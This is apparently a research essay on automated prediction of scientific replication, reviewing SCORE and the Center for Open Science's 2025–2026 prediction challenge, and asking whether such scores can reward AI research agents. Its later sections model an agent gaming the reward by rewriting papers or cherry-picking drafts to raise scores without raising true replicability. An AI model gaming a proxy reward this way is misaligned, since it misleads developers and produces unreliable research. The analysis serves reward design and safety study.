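Two members of the Center for Open Science were slightly more positive. Its executive director, Brian Nosek, told The New York Times that the AI was picking up "some kind of signal", and Andrew Tyner said there might be something there, although the results were still unimpressive. Both this view and the less positive one could be right, because a small test can't distinguish a weak signal from none. With 37 replications, for example, a predictor needs an AUC of about 0.69 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

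Training on expert opinion may be part of the problem, though there were good reasons to do it. SCORE had expert forecasts for about 3,000 papers but replications for only 164, and more examples usually make a better model. An averaged forecast is also less noisy than a single replication. If a claim has a 60% chance of replicating, one replication labels it 0 or 1, while good forecasters would on average put it close to 0.6. If the experts' errors were random, a model could average them out and become more accurate than the experts.

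Expert opinion is only partly about replicability, so a model that agrees with the experts may not predict replication outcomes. The experts' AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 between their forecasts and the outcomes, under the same bell-curve assumption as before. Suppose a model's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the experts' forecasts. If the model has learned the informative and uninformative parts of their opinion equally well, its correlation with the outcomes is 0.5 × 0.45, or about 0.22, which gives an AUC of about 0.63. If it has learned only the uninformative part, its AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

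A model trained on expert opinion could easily learn the uninformative part of it. The 2022 prototype's designers noted that researchers base their assessments partly on the reputation of journals, and six of the 41 features measure a journal's standing. The model can therefore learn to favor prestigious journals, whether or not their papers replicate more often. An expert may also notice that a manipulation seems too weak to produce the reported effect, but none of the features records this. The experts were also too optimistic on average, so a model trained on their labels would learn to give scores that are too high.

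An agent rewarded with such a model would learn to write papers that the model predicts experts will believe. The model can mispredict what experts believe, and experts are sometimes wrong about which findings replicate. Training the model to match the experts better would fix only the first problem.

### Mixing human and software traders

Chakravorti and colleagues instead trained the synthetic market on 402 real replication outcomes, including 89 from SCORE. They tested it on 30 other SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. In April 2023 they ran markets with software traders alone, markets with humans alone, and hybrid markets with both. Only economics, sociology and psychology had human-only markets. The 97 researchers who took part received the papers two days in advance, traded for 12 hours, and had $25 to invest in each market. They could not look up the outcomes, which were not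 yet public.

The final prices that Chakravorti and colleagues list don't support their conclusion that hybrid markets consistently matched or outperformed the alternatives. In the table, a price above 0.50 counts as a prediction of success. The table also includes Brier scores calculated from the same prices. The constant forecast for each set is that set's replication rate.

| Forecaster | Correct, all 30 claims | Brier score, all 30 | Correct, 15 claims with human markets | Brier score, same 15 |
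|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software traders | 17 | 0.249 | 8 | 0.262 |
| Hybrid | 16 | 0.246 | 7 | 0.258 |
| Humans | – | – | 9 | 0.244 |
| Constant forecast | 17 | 0.246 | 8 | 0.249 |

No market was clearly better than the constant forecast. The software traders predicted success for all 30 claims, with prices between 0.61 and 0.76, and were right about the 17 that replicated. An AI-assisted review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, points out that outperforming such a market is weak evidence for the hybrid. Ranking the claims by price gives an AUC of about 0.62 for the software traders and 0.65 for the hybrid, which is better than the 0.5 expected from random ordering, but with 30 claims, chance could easily produce either figure.

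The comparisons within fields are even less reliable because each uses only five claims. In sociology, for example, the hybrid had the lowest mean absolute error, 0.42 against 0.54 for humans alone. Most of that gap comes from one claim, for which the results list a human price of 0.23 but also record the humans as predicting success. If the correct price is 0.77, the human error falls to 0.43 and the hybrid's advantage almost disappears. The PREreview review also notes that Chakravorti and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates for any of these comparisons.

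The trial also helps to explain the prototype's 89% accuracy. In 2022, the market left two thirds of the papers unscored. Chakravorti and colleagues chose settings for the later version partly so that a realistic number of traders would take part, and every claim received a score. Accuracy was lower, which suggests that the prototype's high accuracy depended on leaving difficult papers unscored.

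The software traders were trained on replication outcomes and were also unreliable, so the use of expert opinion can't fully explain SCORE's results. A shortage of outcomes in most fields may be part of the reason. Psychology supplied 252 of the 402 training studies, while political science supplied six and education five. However, the software traders had their largest average error in psychology, so more examples did not obviously help.

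## The Predicting Replicability Challenge of 2025 and 2026

DARPA had limited SCORE's automated work to three teams and asked them to match expert opinion. The Center for Open Science later opened the problem to anyone and judged entries against replication outcomes instead. Its Predicting Replicability Challenge, funded by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, had three rounds between October 2025 and June 2026. No team beat a constant forecast of 0.5 in the first round, every team did in the second, and about half did in the third, when the claims came from a new field.

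### How the contest worked

Teams trained their systems on the outcomes of earlier replication projects. They then received claims with undisclosed outcomes and gave each claim a confidence score. They could use any automated method, including language models and agents built on them.

For each claim, the Center for Open Science supplied details of the article, the result that replicators had tested and, where available, its effect size and p-value. One claim, with p = 0.006, was that people who perceived more conflict between their goals felt more pressed for time. Under Vu and Faridani's formula, with their estimates for psychology, a result that strong has a little over a 0.4 chance of replicating at the same sample size. Every team could therefore make a reasonable forecast before opening the paper.

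The Center ranked entries by Brier score. According to the contest rules, a team could submit up to three sets of scores per round, and only its best set counted toward the prizes, which ranged from $3,375 to $15,000.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions due | October 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| Source of replications | SCORE | SCORE | Replicability Project: Health Behavior |
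| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Median AUC | 0.53 | 0.66 | – |
| Median accuracy | 51% | 63% | – |
| Replication rate, top-scored fifth | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, bottom-scored fifth | – | 33% | 29% |

### From no signal to some signal

In Round 1, every team did better than random forecasts, which average a Brier score of about 0.33, but worse than answering 0.5 every time, which scores 0.25. The teams' forecasts contained almost no information, since claims replicated about half the time whatever forecast they received. Moving forecasts away from 0.5 therefore only worsened the Brier score. For example, if a team gives half the claims 0.3 and the other half 0.7, and 50% of each group replicates, its Brier score is 0.29.

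The Center for Open Science then released the Round 1 outcomes as extra training data, and the teams scored another 130 SCORE claims. This time, the Center reports, scores were slightly higher for claims that replicated, centering on nearly 0.6 compared with 0.5 for claims that failed, though most of the two distributions overlapped. Claims scored below 0.3 replicated more often than predicted, and claims scored above 0.9 replicated less often. Median accuracy was 63%, compared with 55% for always predicting success.

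Nobody has isolated the cause of the improvement. Practice can't be the whole explanation, because seven of the fifteen teams were new and also beat 0.25. The additional outcomes are a more likely reason. They came from the same program as the test claims, so a system could learn what SCORE's papers and replications were like, including how often the replications succeeded.

Information may also have leaked between rounds. SCORE's 274 replicated claims came from only 164 papers, and the first two rounds used 262 claims in total, so many of these probably shared a paper with another claim. If the organisers put claims from the same paper in different rounds, a system could have used the outcome of one to predict the other, which could have inflated its score.

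According to the Center for Open Science's preprint on these two rounds, the top models matched or outperformed earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison set. The median team probably still did worse than the experts, whose AUC of 0.76 is based on only 37 claims.

### Why the results got worse in Round 3

The third round used claims from health behavior research. The teams scored 46 claims, 41 of which had a completed replication when the Center for Open Science analyzed the results. The Center suggests that weaker calibration did more harm than weaker ranking. Claims with the highest scores replicated far less often than predicted. The Center's partial explanation is that the teams had trained on rounds in which 52% and 55% of claims replicated, and may have expected a similar rate.

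The lower base rate can explain only a small part of the decline. If a team's scores were too high by 0.08 on average, that error adds 0.08², or about 0.006, to its Brier score. This could raise a Brier score from 0.247 to 0.253, but it can't explain the several much higher scores the Center mentions.

Weaker ranking probably worsened the Brier score more than the base rate did. The gap between the top and bottom fifths shrank from 45 percentage points to 32. The Center calls this drop modest, but resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures separation, depends on squared distances. If replication rates rise in even steps from the bottom fifth to the top, resolution fell by half, from about 0.025 to 0.013. That worsens the Brier score by 0.012, twice the effect of the base rate. Overconfidence at the top of the scale would have to explain the rest.

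Chance also matters because the test had only 41 claims. A predictor that assigns every claim a probability of either 0.3 or 0.7, and is on the right side of 0.5 for 65% of claims in the long run, has an expected Brier score of 0.23. On 41 claims, it would still have about a one-in-four chance of scoring above 0.25, compared with one in ten on 130 claims. Some of the seven teams that missed the baseline may therefore have had a useful predictor but bad luck. Since all fifteen teams predicted the same claims, an unusual set of outcomes would have worsened many of their scores at once.

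The field, the replication project, the base rate and the sample size all changed together, so Round 3 can't show how much of the decline was due to the new field. The decline is consistent with the warning from Molly Crockett and colleagues that replication predictors lose accuracy on research unlike their training set. The scores looked normal despite the loss of calibration. This is especially awkward for a developer who uses a predictor as a reward, because they can't detect the problem until someone runs replications in the new field.

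### The best of three submissions

The Center's comparisons of the three rounds use each team's best set of scores, which it identified after the outcomes were known. This makes the teams look better than they were. Suppose a team submits three sets, each with an expected Brier score of 0.25. On 41 claims, chance shifts each result by roughly 0.03. If the three results varied independently, the best would average about 0.225, which looks like skill. A team's submissions are usually similar, so the real advantage is smaller. It is greatest in Round 3, which has the smallest sample.

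The selection makes the Round 1 result look weaker, since even the best of three attempts scored worse than a constant prediction. The selection probably made little difference to the Round 2 count, because the Center's preprint reports that nearly all models, not only each team's best, scored below 0.25.

The rule also gives teams a reason to make their three sets different. A team could center one on a replication rate of 45%, another on 55% and a third on 65%, and then be judged on whichever best matched the outcomes. A developer building a reward has to choose one predictor before knowing any outcomes, so a team's average submission is a better guide to the performance they would get.

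### The target of 0.20

Before Round 3, the Center wrote that models would need to score consistently below 0.20 for automated prediction to be a viable way to evaluate research. A perfectly calibrated predictor could reach 0.20 by, for example, splitting the claims into two equal groups, one in which 72% of the claims replicate and one in which 28% do.

The field as a whole is some way from that target. Even with perfect calibration, the pooled Round 2 scores would have reached only about 0.22 and the Round 3 scores about 0.24, again assuming even steps between the fifths. The winning teams may have done better than the pool. The target could also be out of reach for some sets of claims. If every claim's true chance of replicating were either 30% or 70%, a forecaster who knew those chances exactly would still score 0.21.

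In April 2026, between the second and third rounds, the Center's Brian Nosek told The New York Times that AI would have to become a lot more accurate before anyone could use it on its own. The Round 3 results are consistent with that view.

### What the leading teams built

The rules require each team to publish its scores and an informative description of its methods when the contest ends, but not the model itself. No leading team appears to have published a description yet. In August 2026 the Center for Open Science promised a fuller analysis for the fall, including a comparison with SCORE's automated systems, but that doesn't seem to have appeared either. The Round 3 results are the newest item on the Center's list of posts by Andrew Tyner.

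Without the methods, nobody outside the teams can tell whether language models did better than a random forest, or whether either did better than a formula that uses only the supplied p-values. The Center's published baselines for Round 1 were a constant and a set of random numbers, which are both easier to beat than such a formula. Outsiders also cannot tell which features of a paper the best systems rely on, and a developer would need to know this before using the systems' scores to reward an agent.

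### Language models and memorised outcomes

Testing a language model on past replications is harder than testing a random forest because the results may be in its training data. The outcomes of the Reproducibility Project: Psychology and the Many Labs projects have been public for years, and people have discussed them at length online. Suppose a model has memorised half the outcomes in a test where half the claims replicated, and guesses the rest. It would be right 75% of the time, about as often as SCORE's experts, but would do no better than chance on new claims.

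Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that language models could recall exact economic and financial figures from before their training cutoff, even when instructed to respect a historical date. They argue that once a model has seen an outcome, no test on that outcome can separate forecasting skill from memory, because either could produce the same answer.

Testing only on events after the training cutoff is better, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes several ways it can fail. Stated cutoffs are approximate, and models sometimes have information about later events. A search tool can also reveal such information, even if the search is limited to older pages. For example, a search for "January 6th" restricted to 2020 returns an unusual number of pages about US politics, because the search engine's ranking reflects events in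 2021. A model may also have access to human forecasts of the same events, so a finding that it matches human forecasters can be circular. This could easily happen with replications, since several projects published their prediction market prices along with the results.

*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) shows the effect of such leaks most clearly, though on a different task. It tested whether language models could forecast the completion of Phase 3 cancer trials, using a registry snapshot of 2,366 trials. The models recognised most of the trials and recalled many of the outcomes. Holding out trials by the date their results were posted could not rule out recall. Even the simple statistical baseline got most of its skill from a leak, a registry field that recorded the outcome. The best model still had an AUC of about 0.72 on outcomes dated after the training cutoffs,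 so some of the skill was real. That figure happens to be close to what the better replication predictors achieve.

Few studies have tested language models directly on replications. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) did so by using models as simulated participants instead of asking them for forecasts. The researchers gave GPT-4o and three small open models the questions from 14 studies in Many Labs 2, collected many answers to each, and checked whether the simulated data showed the original effect. In one of the studies, participants say whether they would travel 20 minutes to another store for a discount. People are more willing to travel when the discounted item is the cheaper one, and a replication with 7,228 participants found the same effect.

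The best model had an F1 score of 77%. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. Nine of the 14 studies had replicated, so if a positive means a successful replication, always answering "replicates" would score 78%. If a positive means a failure, 77% is a good result, since always answering "fails" would score only 53%. However, 14 studies are too few to establish much. The simulation also does little to rule out memorised results, because all the models came out years after Many Labs 2 and the discount question is well known. A model could give the typical human answer because it has seen descriptions of the experiment.

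The same simulation method has worked much better for forecasting original experiments. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026) used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 preregistered survey experiments, which had 119,330 real participants and measured 469 effects. In the working paper, *Predicting results of social science experiments using large language models*, predicted effects correlated with actual effects at 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data, so memorization is unlikely to explain the accuracy.

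Predicting replication is harder than these figures suggest. The 70 experiments were preregistered and used nationally representative samples, so there was less room for the selective reporting that makes published findings fail to replicate. A replication predictor also has to distinguish between claims that all had a positive result the first time. A model that can tell large effects from negligible ones across many experiments can still be poor at telling which of two significant, plausible findings was a fluke.

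The Predicting Replicability Challenge is better protected against memorised outcomes than any other test of replication predictors so far. SCORE's outcomes were not public when teams submitted their Round 1 scores. The Round 2 deadline was January 7, 2026, nearly three months before The New York Times reported that the SCORE researchers were publishing their papers. In Round 3, some replications were still unfinished when the Center did its analysis.

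Hiding the outcomes doesn't remove every advantage of hindsight. SCORE's papers came out between 2009 and 2018, and a language model's training data may include years of later criticism, follow-up studies and failed attempts to extend the findings. Using this information is legitimate when the aim is to sort old papers. But a research agent's new claim has no such history, so the contest results may overstate how accurate the same system would be as a reward.

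A new contest avoids this problem by using experiments whose results have not yet been reported. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, which opens in December 2026 with $500,000 in prizes for its pilot, asks teams to forecast the results of randomized trials from their pre-analysis plans. A forecaster who sees only the plan can't be influenced by how the researchers later describe their findings. But the contest tests forecasts of original results, so it won't directly measure how well forecasters predict replication.

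### Choosing what to replicate

An AUC of 0.66 is enough to be useful for existing papers, which weren't written to score well with a predictor. Suppose a funder has 1,000 published claims, can afford to replicate 200, and wants to find as many unreliable ones as possible. At Round 2's rates, replicating 200 at random would find about 90 failures, and replicating the 200 with the lowest scores would find about 134. At Round 3's rates, the numbers are about 108 and 142. The scores helped in both rounds, even though calibration was worse in Round 3.

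The scores are much less suitable for deciding which claims to accept without checking. Among the fifth of claims with the highest scores, 22% failed to replicate in Round 2 and 39% in Round 3. The scores are also not a safe way to estimate how much of a literature would replicate, because their average can reflect the success rate of the training data.

In AI Snake Oil, two critics of the Uzzi team's psychology model doubted that machine learning would ever be good enough for important decisions about replicability, partly because there are so few outcomes to train on and research is so varied. Round 2 is mild evidence against the concern about too few outcomes, since scores improved sharply after the teams received 132 more from the same program, but Round 3 supports the concern about how varied research is.

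Human forecasters haven't solved the problem either. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, ran markets on classic findings in social psychology and decision making. Prices correlated at 0.43 with the outcomes, and the researchers concluded that running a replication is much more informative about a finding than any forecast. A funder who uses scores only to choose which replications to run gets that evidence anyway, and a misleading score leads to at most one poorly chosen replication.

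## What a research agent would change to raise its predicted score

When a funder uses confidence scores to decide which studies to replicate, the papers don't change. A research agent rewarded with the scores can try to raise them by choosing which of its finished claims to submit, changing the methods of its studies, or changing the write-up. Choosing among finished claims leaves the papers unchanged, so a predictor that works on the agent's papers before the choice still works after it. Changing the methods can make a claim more or less likely to replicate, but rewriting the paper for the same study and claim doesn't affect the claim's chance of replicating.

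### A worked example

Suppose a predictor gives every claim a raw score. Among claims that would fail to replicate, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Among claims that would replicate, they follow the same curve with a mean of 0.583. Half of all claims replicate. The predictor's AUC is then 0.66, the median that the Center for Open Science reported for Round 2 of its contest. A raw score s converts into a predicted probability p:

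p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.583 × (s − 0.29)))

An average claim has a raw score of 0.29 and a predicted probability of 0.50. The predicted probabilities are perfectly calibrated for papers that were not written to raise their predicted scores.

| What the agent does | Predicted probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Submits an average claim | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Submits the best-scoring of 10 different claims | 0.71 | 0.71 |
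| Submits the best-scoring of 100 different claims | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Submits the best-scoring of 100 drafts of one average claim | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Rewrites an average claim to add 3 units to its raw score | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Adopts a method that makes 70% of its claims replicate | 0.52 on average | 0.70 on average |

Picking the best of 100 different claims works well even with a mediocre predictor. The top claim has a raw score of about 2.9, and claims with that score replicate about 82% of the time, whether or not they were selected from a larger set. The example implies that 70% of the top-scoring fifth of claims replicate, which is between the contest's results for Rounds 2 and 3. It probably overstates replication rates at the very top of the scale, where the contest's forecasts were too high.

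Rewriting a paper can raise its score without making its claim more likely to replicate. An increase of 3 units is large but plausible. In the language model of 299 replications, four modest wording changes raised a predicted probability from 42% to 71%, or about 2 units on this scale. Only about one ordinary paper in 500 would score as high as the rewritten one. The roughly 450 claims in the main replication projects would therefore include about one example, so the predictor is extrapolating at the scores the agent is trying to reach.

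The example of the 100 drafts shows how easily choosing among claims turns into rewriting one. The agent still only picks the draft with the highest score, but all 100 drafts report the same finding. The example assumes that scores vary as much with the wording as they do among different claims with the same outcome. Searching through many analyses of one dataset raises a score in a similar way.

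The last row is the most discouraging for a developer, because a better method raises the true replication rate by 20 percentage points but the average reward by less than 2. Replicable claims score only slightly higher than others. Only about 8% of the variance in raw scores is related to whether a claim replicates, so most of what training reinforces would be unrelated to replication. The reward would be larger if the better method changed something the predictor weighs heavily, such as the p-value.

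A developer who checks only how well the predictor ranks claims could easily miss the problem. If the agent adds 3 units to every paper, the AUC on its papers stays at 0.66, because the order of the claims doesn't change. If it does this to a random half of the papers, the AUC falls to about 0.59. In both cases, the average claim scores far above its real chance of replicating. Lee argues that a tool's reliability always depends on its purpose, and this predictor is reliable for choosing among claims but not for rewarding their author.

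### When the subject of a prediction can respond

Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a better result from a classifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that students do better at school when their parents own more books. A school could use the number of books to select students, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

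Hardt and colleagues describe a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change people's features, but each change carries a penalty. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so Contestant makes a change if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and its penalty is less than 2. Jury's payoff is the share of people whom the rule, applied after any changes, classifies correctly according to their original features.

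If Jury knows the cost, it can sometimes correct for the changes. Suppose a school wants families that originally had at least 50 books, and parents would buy up to 20 more to get a place. The school can require 70. Families that started with 50 or more can reach that number, and the others won't find it worthwhile. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn such rules for a broad class of costs. On data about spam from a Brazilian social network, their method outperformed a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimate of its cost was partly wrong.

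This correction works only if changes are costly for some Contestants, and a research agent can rewrite a paper with almost no effort. If every change costs less than 2, every Contestant can reach any set of features that Jury accepts, so Jury must accept everyone or no one and is no more accurate than a constant forecast. Raising the bar for wording therefore wouldn't help, but raising it for something expensive, such as the number of participants, might.

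Keeping the predictor secret wouldn't help much either. Hardt and colleagues warn that information about a classifier can leak and that outsiders can often infer its rule from its decisions. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models people who don't fully understand how the classifier works or which features cause the outcome. A research agent may start with the same limited understanding, but it gets a score for every claim it submits during training, which is more feedback than almost any human author receives.

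The original game also leaves out changes that improve the true outcome, which are the ones a developer hopes for. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) points out that the standard model assumes true outcomes don't change when features do, so every response to the classifier is gaming. That is accurate for buying unread books, but recruiting more participants can make a finding more likely to replicate.

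### Where the agent spends its effort

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) allows for both kinds of response. In its model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. These actions determine the features that an evaluator sees, and the evaluator can reward only those features.

Their main example is a course graded on a test and homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both marks, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark only, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework mark only. Studying is not the fastest way to raise either mark, but a teacher can still get students to study by carefully choosing how much each mark counts. If the two count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the overall grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If the test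 counts for 80% of the grade, studying still adds 2 points, but cheating adds 2.4.

Now suppose an hour of cheating or copying adds 5 points. A student can replace an hour of studying with 0.4 hours of cheating and 0.4 hours of copying, get the same marks, and have 0.2 hours left over. No weights will make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, an evaluator can get people to put all their effort into an action only if no mix of other actions produces features at least as good with less effort. They also prove that if any scoring rule succeeds, a simple weighted sum of the features can too, so a more complicated predictor can't fix the incentive by combining the same features in a different way. The proof covers only rules that never penalise a better feature, so it doesn't rule out a predictor that lowers the score for a suspicious combination.

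Suppose, as a simplification, that a research agent has 100 units of effort to divide between its method and its write-up. Putting m units into method adds 0.1√m to the raw score of an average claim, and this gain reflects a real improvement. Putting w units into the write-up adds 0.3√w without improving anything. Because of the square roots, each extra unit adds less than the one before. If the agent puts each unit where it raises the score most, it devotes 10 units to method and 90 to the write-up, the split at which one more unit would raise the score equally in either place.

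| How the agent spends its effort | Predicted probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| All on method | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Half on each | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Whatever maximises the score | 0.86 | 0.55 |

If the agent split its effort evenly before training, then training raises its score slightly and makes its claims less likely to replicate. The numbers are invented, but the same result occurs whenever the agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide and each unit raises the score more when spent on the write-up.

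Which changes an agent learns in training also depends on how hard they are to discover. Wording varies from draft to draft, so phrases that score well soon turn up. An agent is much less likely to run a study with three times as many participants by chance, particularly if recruiting them costs money.

The outcome is different if rewriting can add only a limited amount to the raw score, say 1 unit. The agent reaches that limit with about 11 units of effort and puts the other 89 into method. Its claims then replicate 63% of the time, almost as often as if it had put everything into method, although the predictor scores them at 0.76. The reward is inflated, but the agent still learns to do better research. Whether gaming displaces sound methods therefore depends on how far the write-up can raise the score, as well as on how much effort that takes.

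### Why past replications can't identify the right cues

A developer might try to train a predictor using only features that make claims more replicable. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) shows why this is difficult. It defines a classifier's improvement as the average outcome after people have responded to the classifier, minus the average outcome before. A classifier encourages improvement if this difference is positive, and gaming otherwise. In the worked example, the difference is 0.20 for the better method and 0 for rewriting.

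Their example is a company that hires programmers partly by their contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more to get hired will improve. If good programmers simply contribute more, the extra contributions make applicants look better without improving their skills. Either explanation can produce the same correlation in the company's records.

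Miller and colleagues prove that designing good incentives is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which. Suppose a developer had a procedure that found a classifier that encourages improvement whenever one exists. To learn whether feature A causes outcome B or the reverse, the developer could run the procedure on a problem in which people can change only A. It would find a suitable classifier only if A causes B. Repeating this for every linked pair of variables would reveal the direction of every causal link. Observational data generally can't determine all these directions, so they aren't enough to guarantee good incentives either.

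The replication projects supply this kind of data, because they record which features accompanied success but did not randomly assign authors to write longer papers or test interactions. Miller and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't make good incentives impossible. Experiments can establish causes, and background knowledge also helps. We know from statistical theory that a larger sample makes a real effect easier to detect. It is less clear whether a detailed methods section reflects careful research, encourages it, or merely comes from authors who had more space.

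A non-causal feature can sometimes encourage real improvement, so removing every such feature is not necessarily the answer. In one of their examples, X affects the outcome Y, which affects a marker Z, and the classifier uses only Z. People still improve X if changing X and Z together takes less effort than changing Z alone. Suppose X is how carefully a team runs a study and Z is how precisely the paper describes the procedure. Many human researchers would find it easier to describe a careful procedure precisely if they had followed one, so rewarding precise descriptions could encourage care.

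A language model can write a precise description of a procedure whether or not it followed the procedure carefully. Working carefully then makes the description neither easier nor harder to write, and in Miller and colleagues' example the improvement is 0. If working carefully makes the description harder to write, for example because both use the same limited computing budget, the improvement is negative. A cue that encouraged people to do good research could therefore do nothing for an agent's research, or make it worse.

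### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A medical trial that measures how long patients live can take many years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) defines a surrogate endpoint as a biomarker or intermediate outcome intended to replace a clinical endpoint, a measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. A replication predictor's score would similarly stand in for a real replication.

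The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test for a surrogate in 1989. The surrogate must predict the true outcome, and it must also capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. If T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, the second condition for a yes-or-no outcome is:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

This means that once the surrogate's value is known, the treatment a patient received adds no information about the outcome. For a research agent, T is whether the claim replicates, S is the score, and Z is whether the agent changed its behavior to raise the score.

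The predictions stay accurate when the agent chooses among finished claims, since a claim with a predicted probability of 0.82 replicates 82% of the time whether or not the agent picked it. Rewriting a paper to raise its score makes the prediction too high, so the agent gets too much credit. A raw score of 3.29 normally means an 85% chance of replication, but the chance is only 50% if rewriting added 3 units to the score. Using a better method makes the prediction too low, so the agent gets too little credit. A claim with an average score then has a 70% chance of replicating instead of 50%.

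*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard. A surrogate that fails it can still be useful. A more practical test is whether, across several randomized trials, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the true outcome more. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, call this trial-level surrogacy and distinguish it from individual-level surrogacy, which means only that patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.

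Some breast cancer patients have a complete response to drug treatment, meaning that no invasive cancer is detectable at surgery. In a pooled analysis of 12 trials, these patients had relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). But treatments that produced more complete responses did not predictably reduce those events. The table shows R², the share of the variation in treatments' effects on the final outcome that their effects on the surrogate predict.

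| Surrogate | Final outcome | Trials | Patients | Trial-level R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response, breast cancer | Event-free survival | 12 | 11,955 | 0.03 |
| Disease-free survival, HER2-positive breast cancer | Overall survival | 8 | 21,480 | 0.85 |
| Progression-free survival, colorectal cancer, earlier trials | Overall survival | 10 | 1,744 | 0.98 |
| Progression-free survival, colorectal cancer, later trials | Overall survival | 22 | 16,762 | 0.46 |

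Buyse and colleagues explain how a surrogate and a final outcome can be strongly linked in individual patients but only weakly linked across trials. Patients with less dangerous tumors tend to do well on both, so the two are correlated even if changing one does nothing to the other. Papers could show the same pattern if careful researchers both write more precisely and produce results that are more likely to replicate.

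An AUC measured on past papers shows only individual-level surrogacy. The equivalent of a trial-level test would be to train several agents with different rewards, then check whether the agents whose scores rose most also improved most in real replications. A developer who cites an AUC of 0.66, or even 0.90, as evidence that a score is a safe reward makes the mistake that Buyse and colleagues criticise in medicine.

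The table also includes a surrogate that works well, disease-free survival in HER2-positive breast cancer, which could roughly halve the wait for a trial's results. Such success can be temporary, as in colorectal cancer, where progression-free survival predicted overall survival almost perfectly when patients had few other drugs to try afterwards, but much less well in later trials. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* likewise notes that a marker can meet Prentice's criteria for one intervention and fail them for another. A predictor that passed a trial-level test with one agent would therefore need retesting with a more capable agent, which might find changes that the first one missed.

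A surrogate can also improve while the true outcome gets worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* illustrates this "surrogate paradox" with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Patients with more irregular beats were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drugs reduced those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, against a placebo in 1,498 patients who had survived a heart attack. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the researchers stopped the trial early because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die. Similarly, the two-lever agent's score rises from 0.84 to 0.86 while its replication rate falls from 0.60 to 0.55.

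### When the reward would teach sound methods

A predictor could still be a good reward. Some of the cues predictors use reflect sound methods, such as collecting more data, and an agent rewarded for these methods might adopt them much faster than human researchers have.

A more capable predictor could also assess the study's design. Existing text models mostly count or average words, but a language model with access to the protocol, data and code could check whether the sample was large enough, or whether the agent changed its hypothesis after seeing the results. Sound research tends to pass several such checks at once, while many shortcuts help with only one. Kleinberg and Raghavan similarly point out that a restaurant on a review site can pay for good reviews or pay people to visit, but better food brings more of both.

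A more accurate predictor would reward better methods more. With an AUC of 0.90, the method that raises the replication rate from 50% to 70% would increase the average reward by about 10 percentage points, instead of less than 2. But each added unit of raw score would also raise the predicted probability more. A rewrite that added 1 unit to a claim with a predicted probability of 0.50 would raise that probability to 0.86, slightly more than 3 units do with the weaker predictor. A more accurate predictor is therefore a better reward only if superficial edits also move its scores less. An AUC on past papers doesn't measure this, but a developer could measure it without running replications, by rewriting papers without changing their substance and scoring them again.

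The theory suggests four conditions under which an agent would learn sound methods from a predicted score.

1. The score rises with features that cause replication, and by enough to make them worth pursuing. A predictor fitted to past papers may not satisfy this, because sample size alone had almost no correlation with replication in past data.
2. Producing those features honestly costs less than imitating them. A reported sample size is useful only if the agent can't invent participants, and a reported p-value only if the agent can't hide the analyses it discarded.
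3. Edits that don't affect replicability add little to the score, or soon stop adding to it.
4. The agent's claims resemble those the predictor learned from, so that a better method raises the score about as much as it should. An error that is the same for every claim matters less, because adding 10 percentage points to every score wouldn't change which claims an agent preferred.

The second condition is easier to meet with an AI agent than with human authors. A developer who controls the agent's computing environment can log every analysis, keep the original data out of its reach, and take the sample size from the data collection system instead of the paper. The predictor would then score a record that the agent can't edit. The text models tested so far had no such record because they were trained on published papers, so a predictor that used one would need new training data.

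The third condition is the hardest to meet if the predictor scores the agent's prose. A low score doesn't show what is wrong with a study, and an agent in training may find wording that raises the score long before it finds the mistake. Scoring a standard form instead of the prose would prevent most of these edits, but would also lose whatever the text adds to the prediction.

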